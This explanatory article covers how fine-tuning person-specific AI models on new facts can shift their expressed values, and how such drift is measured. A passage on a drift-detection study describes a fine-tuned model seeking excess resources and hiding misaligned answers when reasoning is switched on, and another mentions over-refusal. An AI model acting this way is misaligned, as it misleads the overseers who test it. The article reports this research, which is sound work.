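# Keeping a person-specific AI model faithful to the person while it learns new facts

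## What is a person-specific model, and why can new facts endanger it?

A person-specific model is a language model trained or conditioned to answer as one particular person would. A language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one according to those probabilities, and repeating the process. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build general models from text by millions of people. A builder turns a general model, called the base model, into a model of one person by adding that person's writings, speech or interviews, which make up the original corpus. The press and the start-ups that sell person-specific models also call them digital twins, AI doubles or clones.

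Builders want fidelity, meaning that the model's answers match those the person gives or would give. But even a faithful model starts to go out of date once it is finished, because laws and prices change and the person, if still alive, keeps learning about new events. Someone therefore has to keep teaching the model new facts. The most thorough way of doing this changes the same stored numbers that produce the model's version of the person's opinions. This may cause drift, a change in the model's expressed views that the person did not make or endorse.

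### How builders make one

The cheapest method is to describe the person in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the "Digital Me"*, built a digital twin this way on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their database holds a profile of the person, with fields for education, personality, goals, major life events and the conversational habits of friends. It also holds a growing store of memories from conversations and wearable devices. When somebody writes to the twin, software ranks the memories, using a decay function to set priorities, and adds the best matches to GPT-4o's prompt along with the profile.

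Retrieval means fetching stored passages when a question is asked, and it works as well on a diary as on a shelf of books. According to Coll and colleagues, it usually relies on a fixed store of documents, which handles new or very personal information badly. Their store keeps growing, but GPT-4o itself stays the same with either kind of store.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on the corpus. The best-known case is a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. They then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model, and asked people to pick out his real answers. Experts on his work were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The imitation was impressive, but the test measured whether an answer could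 pass for Dennett's, and some of the model's answers were far from anything he believed. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can now ask him what he thinks of a new discovery.

More recent work shows the same gap between sounding like someone and agreeing with them. Hosseini, Mahoor and Dodge (2026), in *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on interview transcripts from five people aged 77 to 83, adding marks for pauses and tempo. They had a classifier guess which of the five had produced a given answer. Using one set of text features, it was right 48.6% of the time for the people's real answers, 44.2% for the twins' and 19.9% for an ordinary GPT model's, which is about what chance would give. So fine-tuning carried over something personal. But the features were sentence meaning and sentiment, and the other test was whether the answers still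 predicted the person's score on a screening test for cognitive impairment. Neither test measures whether a twin would take the same position as the person in an argument.

It isn't always clear which method a double uses. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, "trained" an agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). He made it with Anthropic's Claude and calls it the "Jeremy Allaire skill". A Claude skill is usually a folder of instructions and documents that the model reads when needed, so he probably used prompting and retrieval rather than training in the technical sense.

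### What people use them for

Allaire first wanted help with drafts, but he now lets his more than 1,000 employees talk to the bot before they bring something to him. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky sends people who want advice to Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. The start-up Sensay plans to sell companies AI versions of departing employees, which would serve as a sort of consultant. IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader* describes Sam Sidhu of Customers Bank, whose twin helped with part of the bank's earnings call for the first quarter of 2026. Lou Shipley, who teaches at Harvard Business School, offered his double for student meetings, but found that the students "actually want to meet me", as he told The Straits Times.

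How much drift matters depends on what the model is allowed to do. An outdated Lennybot gives a founder mediocre advice. The consultant Mark Thomas told IT Brew that finance and risk chiefs already use twins to help them make decisions. He spent five weeks building guardrails into his own twin, including rules on when it must pass a decision to a human. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes persistent agents that act for a user across many tasks and carry the user's "value commitments" as well as preferences. If such an agent's views shift, it will act on the changed views in the user's name, perhaps for months before anyone notices.

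Retrieval leaves the model untouched, so adding a document for each new fact is sensible for many purposes. Wu and colleagues argue against relying on it because stored memories never cover everything, preferences depend on context, and people are inconsistent. A system that looks up what someone once said can therefore fail on a question that person never addressed. Their position paper lists a user model that generalizes across tasks "while remaining stable yet updateable" as an open problem, but does not solve it. Fine-tuning might capture how a person reasons, beyond the particular things they said, but it has a drawback that retrieval mostly avoids.

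### Why learning one sentence changes other answers

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers by which it multiplies and adds its way from the words of a question to the probabilities for the next token. A large language model has billions of them. Fine-tuning means training those weights further on a small, chosen set of texts. The trainer takes a question *x* with the answer *y* that the person gave, and computes a loss, a single number for how badly the model predicted that answer. Hosseini and colleagues use the standard one:

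$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

averaged over all the training examples. Here θ stands for all the weights together and *p* for the probability the model gives to the person's real answer. If that probability is 1, the loss is 0. If it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

Next the trainer computes the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight, which tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way:

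$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Repeating the step over the corpus, perhaps thousands of times, makes the person's answers the likely ones.

This rule can also change the model's answers on subjects the training sentence doesn't mention, because the weights that help produce an answer about tax also help produce answers about everything else. A toy model with two weights shows the effect (the numbers are invented). Suppose the score for the correct tax answer is *w*₁ + 2*w*₂, and the score for the answer "the state may execute murderers" is 3*w*₁ + *w*₂. To raise the tax score, a step of size 0.1 adds 0.1 to the first weight and 0.2 to the second. Both scores rise by 0.5, although the training included nothing about executions. If the execution score had been 2*w*₁ − *w*₂, the two changes would have cancelled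 and that score would have stayed the same.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, worked out the general version for language models. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates it, one step of training on the pair (*x*, *y*) changes the model's log-probabilities on some other prompt *x′* by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(x') \; \mathcal{K}(x', x) \; \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

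with an error that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. 𝒢 is the prediction gap, the distance between what the model predicted and what the training text contained. A fact the model already predicts well produces almost no push, and a surprising one produces a strong push. 𝒦 measures how similar the two prompts are in the only sense that matters to training, namely how far their gradients point along the same weights (this is what made the difference in the toy). 𝒜 is a normalizing factor that depends on the model's current probabilities for *x′*. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares the whole thing to mechanics: the force comes from the gap, and the other two terms shape it before it reaches its target.

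So a lesson affects the model's answers to other questions most when the lesson is surprising and the network treats those questions as similar to it. The network may treat questions as similar when a person would not. A lawyer would see little in common between a question about tax and one about capital punishment, but both may concern what the state is entitled to do, and both may call for the same firm tone.

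The formula covers only one training step and predicts one token at a time, whereas real answers run to hundreds of tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies it to over-refusal, in which a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests also refuses harmless ones. The paper uses only the first token, because earlier work found that this token largely determines whether a model refuses. This shortcut is less suited to a considered opinion, which may take several sentences to express. Ren and Sutherland also use their framework to suggest why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with facts it learned for another, though they call this explanation hypothetical.

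None of this work looked at a particular person's moral views. The mathematics shows that a tax lesson can change an answer about executions, but how much it does so in practice has to be measured.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated an extreme form of this problem. They taught a small neural network the sums that involve adding one, then trained it only on the sums that involve adding two. As it learned the second set, its accuracy on the first dropped sharply. Children don't forget how to add one when they learn to add two, so the result counted against such networks as models of human memory. This sharp loss of earlier learning when a network is trained only on new data became known as catastrophic forgetting.

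In 1999, Robert French reviewed ten years of attempts to cure forgetting in neural networks and traced the problem to overlap. A network spreads each thing it learns over many shared weights, which also lets it generalize to cases it wasn't trained on. Giving each item its own weights stops the forgetting but also removes much of the generalization. By the early 1980s, Stephen Grossberg had described the wider tension between keeping what was learned earlier (stability) and learning something new (plasticity) as the stability-plasticity dilemma. A network with frozen weights keeps everything it has learned but can't learn anything new, while one that adjusts freely to each new example soon retains little besides the latest ones.

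A modern language model is very different from McCloskey and Cohen's network, and a short update is unlikely to erase all of a person's opinions. But a much smaller change is enough to harm a person-specific model. If "never" softens to "only in the most extreme cases", the model now expresses a position the person rejects, and a test of general ability would not detect the change.

Several methods from continual learning, the study of training a model on one thing after another, could serve as an anchor that holds an updated model near its original state. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes during training to the weights judged important for earlier data. Replay mixes earlier material, such as the person's original writings or the earlier model's own answers, into each new round of training. A third method freezes the base model and puts all new learning into an adapter, a small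 set of added weights.

### The judge and the power plant

An invented example helps explain what an anchor should achieve. A law school has fine-tuned a model on forty years of a retired judge's rulings, lectures and letters. When asked about capital punishment, the model answers that the state must never execute anyone. When asked about an old nuclear plant nearby, it answers that the plant should stay open because it is the cheapest available source of low-carbon power.

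Both answers are faithful on the day the school finishes the model, but they depend on facts in different ways. The first expresses a core commitment, a value or principle the person would keep through ordinary changes in factual information. The judge would still oppose executions after seeing good evidence that they deter murder. The second expresses a fact-dependent view, which the judge holds because of a belief about cost and would revise if that belief proved false. The same topic can involve either kind of view. Another judge might oppose executions only because courts convict innocent people, and that opposition could weaken if courts stopped making such mistakes. Someone else might defend nuclear power as a matter of principle. The distinction depends on how the particular person would respond to learning that the fact had changed, which a corpus doesn't always reveal.

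The school now wants to teach the model two things. One is a set of new tax rules, which bear on neither opinion. The other is a report, which we may suppose is sound, that the plant has become the dearest low-carbon option. If all goes well, the model's answers will develop like this:

| Question | Before | After the tax rules | After the plant report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the tax rules require? | The old rules | The new rules | The new rules |
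| May the state ever execute anyone? | Never | Never | Never |
| Which low-carbon option costs most? | Not the plant | Not the plant | The plant |
| Should the plant stay open? | Yes, it is the cheapest | Yes, it is the cheapest | Whatever the judge would conclude |

The bottom right cell is the awkward one because the report removes the judge's reason for keeping the plant open but doesn't show whether the judge would now close it. The judge may have another reason to keep it open, such as the jobs at the plant, that never needed mentioning while the cost argument was enough. Without such a reason, the judge would presumably favour closing it. A model that still calls the plant the cheapest option has failed to learn the new fact. But the report doesn't justify turning the model against nuclear power in general.

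An anchor can therefore be too weak, in which case learning the tax rules may change the model's answer about executions. It can also be too strong and may preserve the answer about the plant as firmly as the commitment. The model's answers will then keep supporting the plant for a reason the judge would have dropped.

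## How can anyone tell whether the model still holds the person's commitments?

An anchor can only keep a model the way it started. If the model misstates the judge's view on executions when the law school finishes it, a perfect anchor will preserve that error through every later update. The school therefore has to measure fidelity, which compares the model's answers with the judge's, separately from retention, which compares the updated model's answers with its earlier ones.

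### How faithful is the model at the start?

The best-known estimate comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and their views on current issues. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The participants and their simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as religion, race relations and public policy.

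The headline figure is 85%, but the simulations matched only 68.85% of people's answers. Two weeks after the first round the participants answered everything again, and they repeated just 81.25% of their own answers. Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

$$\frac{68.85\%}{81.25\%} \approx 0.85$$

This is test-retest normalization, and the reason for it is sound. People misread questions or waver between two options, and nobody should fault a model for missing an answer that the person wouldn't give twice. In the conceptual paper *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) goes further and argues that a clone should match the whole spread of answers the person might give.

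The ratio is too lenient a measure for commitments, though. Out of 100 questions, the simulation gets about 31 wrong, and the person changes their answer to about 19. Even if the simulation missed all 19 of those, it would also miss about 12 questions that the person answered the same way both times. Some of those 12 may be trivial, but a core commitment should be among the stable answers, so the person's inconsistency can't explain a miss on one.

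Random guessing would match 27% of the answers, a normalized score of about 0.33. A simulation given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and using a two-hour interview instead raised the score by 0.14. But in games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, simulations based on interviews were not significantly more accurate than those based on demographics. What a person says about generosity may therefore not be enough to capture their commitment to it.

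Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test at Columbia University. They invited back people whose digital twins had already done well. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset, put the twins' accuracy at 87% of the test-retest benchmark. The new test consisted of 19 studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt. The study has since appeared in Science Advances, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

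Their accuracy score measures closeness, so a near miss earns most of the credit:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between the person's answer and the twin's}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If the person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin picks 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A correlation across people, also computed for each outcome, shows whether people who gave high answers had twins that did too.

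| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than random answers earn. Giving the model the person's 500 answers raised the score by 0.014 over telling it nothing about the person, and by 0.002 over giving it only demographics, a difference that could be chance. The 500 answers helped more with correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how that can happen with an example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the 500 answers might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the second pair gets the order right.

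The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. They also correlated less with the people's answers on political questions and on questions where one answer was socially desirable. These results don't measure core commitments directly, but they suggest that a twin tends to replace an unusual view with the answer the base model would have given, which is worrying for a person with unusual convictions.

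Better data and a newer model reduce the problem. In a 2026 revision, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues reran their simulations on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When the prompt included both the interview and the person's other survey answers, the simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. When the prompt included only demographics, it agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time. People repeated their own answers 80% of the time. So a starting model can recognizably resemble its subject and still be wrong on about a quarter of survey questions.

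### Fitting a person's text without giving the person's answers

Those simulations kept the personal material in the prompt. *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) trained it into adapters, one for each of 150 people, on top of a very small frozen model, Qwen3-0.6B. Each person's corpus consisted of web pages they had visited, fetched using their Google search history. What people read is a weaker guide to their opinions than what they write.

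The adapters learned something individual. Wigbels and colleagues tested each one on pages from its owner's history that were held out of training, and found that it lowered the average loss by 0.380 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms.) The same adapter also improved predictions of other people's pages, but by 0.107 nats less, so most of the gain came from general practice at reading German web pages. The personal part raised the probability of each token by about 11%, on a geometric average.

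The team then used 36 multiple-choice knowledge questions that the participants had answered, leaving out 12 people who had failed the control questions. Match accuracy is the share of questions on which the option the model gave the highest probability is the one the person chose. With uncorrected probabilities, it rose from 27.1% to 32.1%, where chance is 25%. But language models give some phrases a higher probability whatever the question, so the researchers subtracted the score each option received after a neutral prompt containing only the German word for "Answer:". With this correction, match accuracy went from 33.7% to 32.9%, which is not a reliable change.

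The average loss on the options people had chosen did improve, falling by 0.079 nats with the correction in place, but it stayed worse than the loss from giving all four options equal probability. It fell because the adapters made the model better informed. People answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, so a model that learns the right answers will give more probability to most of their answers without learning anything about them as individuals. When a person had chosen a wrong option, training lowered that option's probability by 0.043 on average, more than it lowered the probability of the other wrong options.

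This test measured knowledge, so it can't be read as a test of values. Better information will pull any model towards the correct answer to a factual question, but web text can't settle "May the state ever execute anyone?" in the same way. The model was also tiny and answered about a third of the questions correctly before training. One lesson about measurement does carry over: an adapter can fit a person's text better than other people's and still answer no more like that person.

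### What to measure after an update

The basic tool is a reference set, a fixed list of questions that the school keeps out of training and asks the model after every update. Experimenters already do this, for instance in a study that trains an adapter in three stages. For the judge's model, the list should include questions about executions and the other commitments the school cares about, along with views that depend on facts. The judge should answer as many of the questions as possible, because otherwise the list measures only whether the model has kept its earlier answers. Marking in advance which answers a lesson should change also helps. The plant report, for example, should change the model's answers about costs, and a score that counts this change as a loss rewards the model for failing to learn.

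Retention is then the share of the remaining questions on which the updated model takes the same position as before. It is easy to understand but coarse, since it registers nothing until an answer flips. KL divergence picks up smaller movements. For a question *x* it compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible continuation *y*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) = \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}$$

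The KL divergence between the old and updated models' answers is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. Suppose the old model answers "never" with probability 0.9 and "sometimes" with probability 0.1, and an update changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats. "Never" is still the most likely answer, so a retention score based only on that answer would show no loss. But if ten people asked, about four would now hear "sometimes", up from about one before the update.

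KL divergence compares probabilities and ignores meaning, so a model that starts writing "may never" where it used to write "must never" can produce a large divergence without changing its position. A high value is therefore best treated as a reason to read the answers. The measure also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies that sell models over the internet often withhold.

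Comparing the model with models of other people can show whether it still represents this person in particular. Wigbels and colleagues used 20 other participants for comparison. The law school could build models of two more judges and teach all three the same tax rules. If the three models' answers on executions then become more alike, the training is removing some of what distinguished them. The comparison should also include the untrained base model, because Peng and colleagues' twins were close to it.

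All of these readings contain noise, because an unchanged model may answer the same question differently an hour later. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) estimates this noise by first comparing each model with itself. Kaplan studies safety, for instance whether a fine-tuned model has begun to seek more resources than its task needs. For each such tendency, he wrote 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and he treated the paraphrases of one question as a single piece of evidence because their answers are correlated. Every model answered the whole list twice with nothing changed in between, so any difference between the two runs was noise. On the self-interest questions, that difference was typically about 3 percentage points.

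Kaplan uses that noise floor to calculate the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change the test would catch 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. It equals 2.8 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the random error in the measured difference. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better automatic scorer would not have helped much, because the scorer accounted for at most 16% of the variability and the models' own randomness for most of the rest.

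### Does a fall from 90% to 87% show drift?

Suppose the school asks the judge's finished model 100 reference questions twice, and 90 of the second answers take the same position as the first, so the model is 90% consistent with itself. The school then teaches it the tax rules, asks the same questions again, and finds that 87 answers agree with the original ones.

Even if the true rate of self-agreement were exactly 90%, an unchanged model would score 87 or lower about one time in five. And the school doesn't know the true rate, since its 90% also comes from only 100 questions. Treating the two comparisons as independent, the standard error of the difference is

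$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.87 \times 0.13}{100}} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 percentage points. The 95% interval around the 3-point fall therefore runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 6. (Comparing the answers question by question, as Kaplan does, would usually narrow it.) The minimum detectable drift is 2.8 × 4.5, or roughly 13 points, and catching a 3-point fall reliably would take nearly 1,800 questions.

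The fall isn't evidence of drift worth acting on, but it doesn't rule drift out either. Kaplan reports such results with an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Here the bound is about 10 points either way. The school could tell users that any loss of agreement is probably smaller than this, but that is only modest assurance for a model that produces answers in a judge's name.

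The average also doesn't show which answers changed. All 13 disagreements might be about the best route to the courthouse, or one might be about executions. In a preliminary run across seven tendencies, Kaplan found that the overall score stayed the same while self-interest alone shifted by about 18 points.

To test the commitments themselves, it makes more sense to ask one question many times. Suppose the model answers "never" in 50 out of 50 tries before the tax lesson and in 41 out of 50 afterwards. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3 times in 1,000. The school would have found real drift on that question, even though the average over the full list would have moved by only a fraction of a point. If the school tests 20 commitments this way, it should require stronger evidence for each, because the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm in 20 tests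 by chance.

### How a good score can hide a lost commitment

Likelihood scores average over every token, but a commitment may depend on a single one. If the model's probability for "never" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in a 200-word passage by the judge, the loss on that word rises by 1.1 nats. Averaged over the passage, assuming one token per word for simplicity, the increase is 0.0055 nats per token, about a twentieth of the personal advantage that Wigbels and colleagues measured. Slightly better prediction of the judge's punctuation could cancel it. The model also generates nothing when it scores existing text, so these scores can miss the collapse in generated answers that training on facts sometimes causes.

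Tests of style have the opposite fault, since they measure how the model writes but not which views it holds. A model could keep the judge's long sentences and fondness for Latin while reversing a verdict. In their first version, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the interviews into bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the speaker's way of talking. The normalized survey score fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. This hints that a person's views can be separated from their way of talking, so a model could presumably keep the style and lose the views.

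Reasoning before answering can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it replies, on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers about self-interest were almost the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, but the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 points less often when reasoning was off. A judge's model might likewise reason its way back to the judge's known position, then lose that position when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. This is an inference from safety questions to personal convictions, but running the reference set in both modes takes little compute.

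Questionnaires come closest to testing commitments, but Brunet counts a questionnaire match as only one facet of fidelity to a person. One problem is that fixed options don't record reasons. The judge would tick "oppose" for executions, and so would someone whose only objection is wrongful convictions. If an update replaced the judge's position with that one, the model would still tick "oppose" and would be scored as having retained the position perfectly.

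Scenarios that set values against each other are more revealing. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) wrote 1,501 of them for *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* and checked whether a model's responses fitted people's profiles on the Schwartz scale, which ranks broad values such as security and benevolence. These profiles are too general to include "the state must never execute anyone", but the scenario format would work for testing the judge's model. A question for the reference set could describe a prisoner who has killed two guards, stipulate that he is certainly guilty and that executing him would save lives, and ask for a ruling with reasons. The model should still rule against the execution, for reasons the judge would recognize.

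## Does learning neutral facts change what a model values?

Learning neutral facts can change what a model values, but training on a small amount of plain factual material usually has little measurable effect. Clearer shifts come from long training or from texts that convey an attitude along with their facts. All of this evidence comes from general-purpose models, so applying it to the judge's commitments is an inference.

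### Mathematics, medicine and law

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the law school's worry in *VISA*. They fine-tuned three language models of different sizes on mathematics, medicine and law, and scored each model's values before and after. The scores cover four dimensions that sociologists use to compare cultures: tradition against secular reason, security against self-expression, the group against the individual, and traditional against progressive gender roles.

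A model answers 60 questions, 20 times each by default. GPT-4o then compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and picks the one that is higher on a given dimension, such as individualism. The model's score on that dimension is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o picks the model's answer.

Chen and colleagues say the values shifted sharply, but they show the shifts for the three subjects only on a plot, without figures. They do give numbers for a later run on a set of mathematics problems called MATH-500:

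| Model | Drift, ordinary fine-tuning | Drift, VISA method | Maths score before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After VISA method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.119 | 0.078 | 36.5% | 38.1% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 52.2% | 57.7% | 57.6% |

The only control is the untouched model, whose drift is zero by definition. Chen and colleagues report no second run of the unchanged model, no repeat of the training with a different random seed, no training on a placebo text and no error bars for the drift. They also give no formula for combining the four dimensions into one number.

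The larger model's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because whether it exceeds the noise may depend on how drift was calculated. If the 60 questions divide evenly, each dimension rests on 300 comparisons. In the worst case, where every comparison is a coin toss, two runs of an unchanged model would differ by about 3 percentage points per dimension. If the drift figure is the average change across dimensions, the larger model moved by nearly 8 points, well above that noise. But if it is the straight-line distance across all four dimensions, coin tosses alone would produce about 0.077, which is the larger model's score. The real noise is probably smaller, because the models generated their answers at a setting that allows little randomness.

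### VISA's value rewriter

VISA is also the name of a remedy that puts facts and values in separate models. A frozen model answers the question. A second model, the detector, scores that answer on the ten values of the Schwartz scale, from −1 where the answer opposes a value to 1 where it promotes it. A third turns an instruction such as "make this more conservation-oriented" into a change in those scores. The value rewriter then writes a new version of the answer that should fit the new scores and keep the facts. Chen and colleagues trained it by trial and error, with the reward

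$$R = \big(1 + \cos(v_{\text{rewrite}}, v_{\text{target}})\big) + C(y_{\text{original}}, y_{\text{rewrite}})$$

The cosine is highest when the rewrite's ten scores are in the same proportions as the target's. *C*, the consistency score, is another model's estimate of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other. Training raised consistency from 0.23 to 0.87 and the cosine from 0.67 to 0.71. GPT-4o-mini, given only a short instruction, scored 0.84 and 0.69, so the trained model's advantage over plain prompting is small.

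In the mathematics run, the rewriter worked on training data. The system sampled many value profiles, generated training texts to fit each one, briefly trained a copy of the model on them, and shifted its search towards the profiles that gave good mathematics performance with little drift. Drift fell by 35% on the small model and 43% on the large one, with almost no loss in mathematics performance. But the search optimised the same two measures that the results report, so the results overstate how well it works. A fairer test would measure drift on questions not used in the search.

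Schwartz profiles are too general to capture the judge's position on executions, so a rewriter could match its target profile and still give reasons the judge would reject.

### Models pick up the stance of their training texts

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances throughout training, not just at the beginning and end. They built 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and the death penalty, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. A model answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

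The researchers trained raw Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, which had not yet learned to behave as assistants, on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions with answers. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them values.

WildChat and Alpaca both changed the models' stances anyway, and quickly. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of training. Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets' own leanings. Among the passages on the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

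However, when Bhatia and colleagues looked at 500 of WildChat's neutral passages, 62% were refusals or close to it, and only 38% weighed both sides. Much of what the models learned was therefore to decline the question.

Developers usually follow this stage with preference training, which shows the model two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three common algorithms for it (PPO, DPO and SimPO) and concluded that it changed stances little. Most of their results fit that conclusion, but in one run SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points. They attribute the small changes to standard datasets, in which the better and worse answers usually take the same side and differ in length or tone, so comparing them teaches the model hardly anything about values.

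To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the opposing answer was always the preferred one, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's probability of opposing the death penalty by 81 points. PPO raised it by only 14, probably because PPO penalizes moving away from the starting model, and SimPO hardly changed it. So the lack of contrast between paired answers explains much of the earlier stability, and the choice of algorithm explains some of the rest.

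Training the judge's model on texts that take a stance could therefore quickly change its stance on executions. But WildChat includes political arguments, so these results don't show that a page of tax rules would have the same effect.

### How much plain training does it take?

Mathematics problems are a better stand-in for tax rules. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on school-level word problems, and in other runs on engineering, law and cybersecurity. They kept the data and settings fixed and varied the objective, the quantity that training minimizes. They then measured how often the model's answers to personality questions matched the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

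With ordinary fine-tuning, most shifts in the model's values stayed within the margin of error at small and medium amounts of training. They became clear only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, very roughly the length of four to eight novels. The legal material caused less drift than the mathematics. Scores on standard tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly flat, so the changes were fairly specific.

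Two objectives showed virtually no drift at any amount. One adds the KL divergence from the original model to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}})$$

(The paper has a minus sign here, presumably by mistake, since it would reward the model for moving away.) A larger λ penalizes the model more for changing its answers to the training questions.

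The other is odds ratio preference optimization, or ORPO, which trains on good answers while pushing down the probability of bad ones. Here the bad answers were unsafe ones, so ORPO's stability may come partly from training against unsafe behaviour, which ordinary fine-tuning did not include. That can't fully explain it, because DPO also trained on unsafe answers as bad examples and drifted. ORPO also learned less, and a model that changes less overall will drift less too. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while the model trained with inoculation prompting, a method whose drift was close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, solved 73.5%.

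Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that a steady score on these personality questions doesn't show that everything else stayed the same. A model of a judge could start allowing executions while still showing no narcissism.

### What moves the answers?

The best-supported cause of a change in values is the attitudes expressed in the new texts. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions, all factually defensible and in dry academic prose. GPT-4.1 moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment when trained on the right-leaning answers, and to the left when trained on the left-leaning ones. The questions and training procedure were the same, so the slant of the answers must account for the difference.

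When asked open questions about social groups, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. Its math score stayed within a point of the original's, so it would have passed an ordinary test of ability. Even training on the balanced set moved the model to the right, which suggests that balance is hard to achieve by eye. Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, though less far, so retrieval doesn't entirely avoid the problem either.

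Larger datasets show a similar association. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the political leanings of models' training data and those of their answers, though correlation doesn't establish cause. If the law school teaches the tax rules from a pamphlet by a taxpayers' lobby, it may also teach the lobby's view of the state.

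Shared representations could change a model's answers even if the training text expresses no attitude, as in the toy model with two weights. The mathematics results fit this explanation, since math word problems express no political views, but they don't prove it. A direct test would measure how closely the gradient of the training text aligns with the gradient of each value question, then check whether the answers with the closest alignment changed most. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Vennemeyer and colleagues ran this test.

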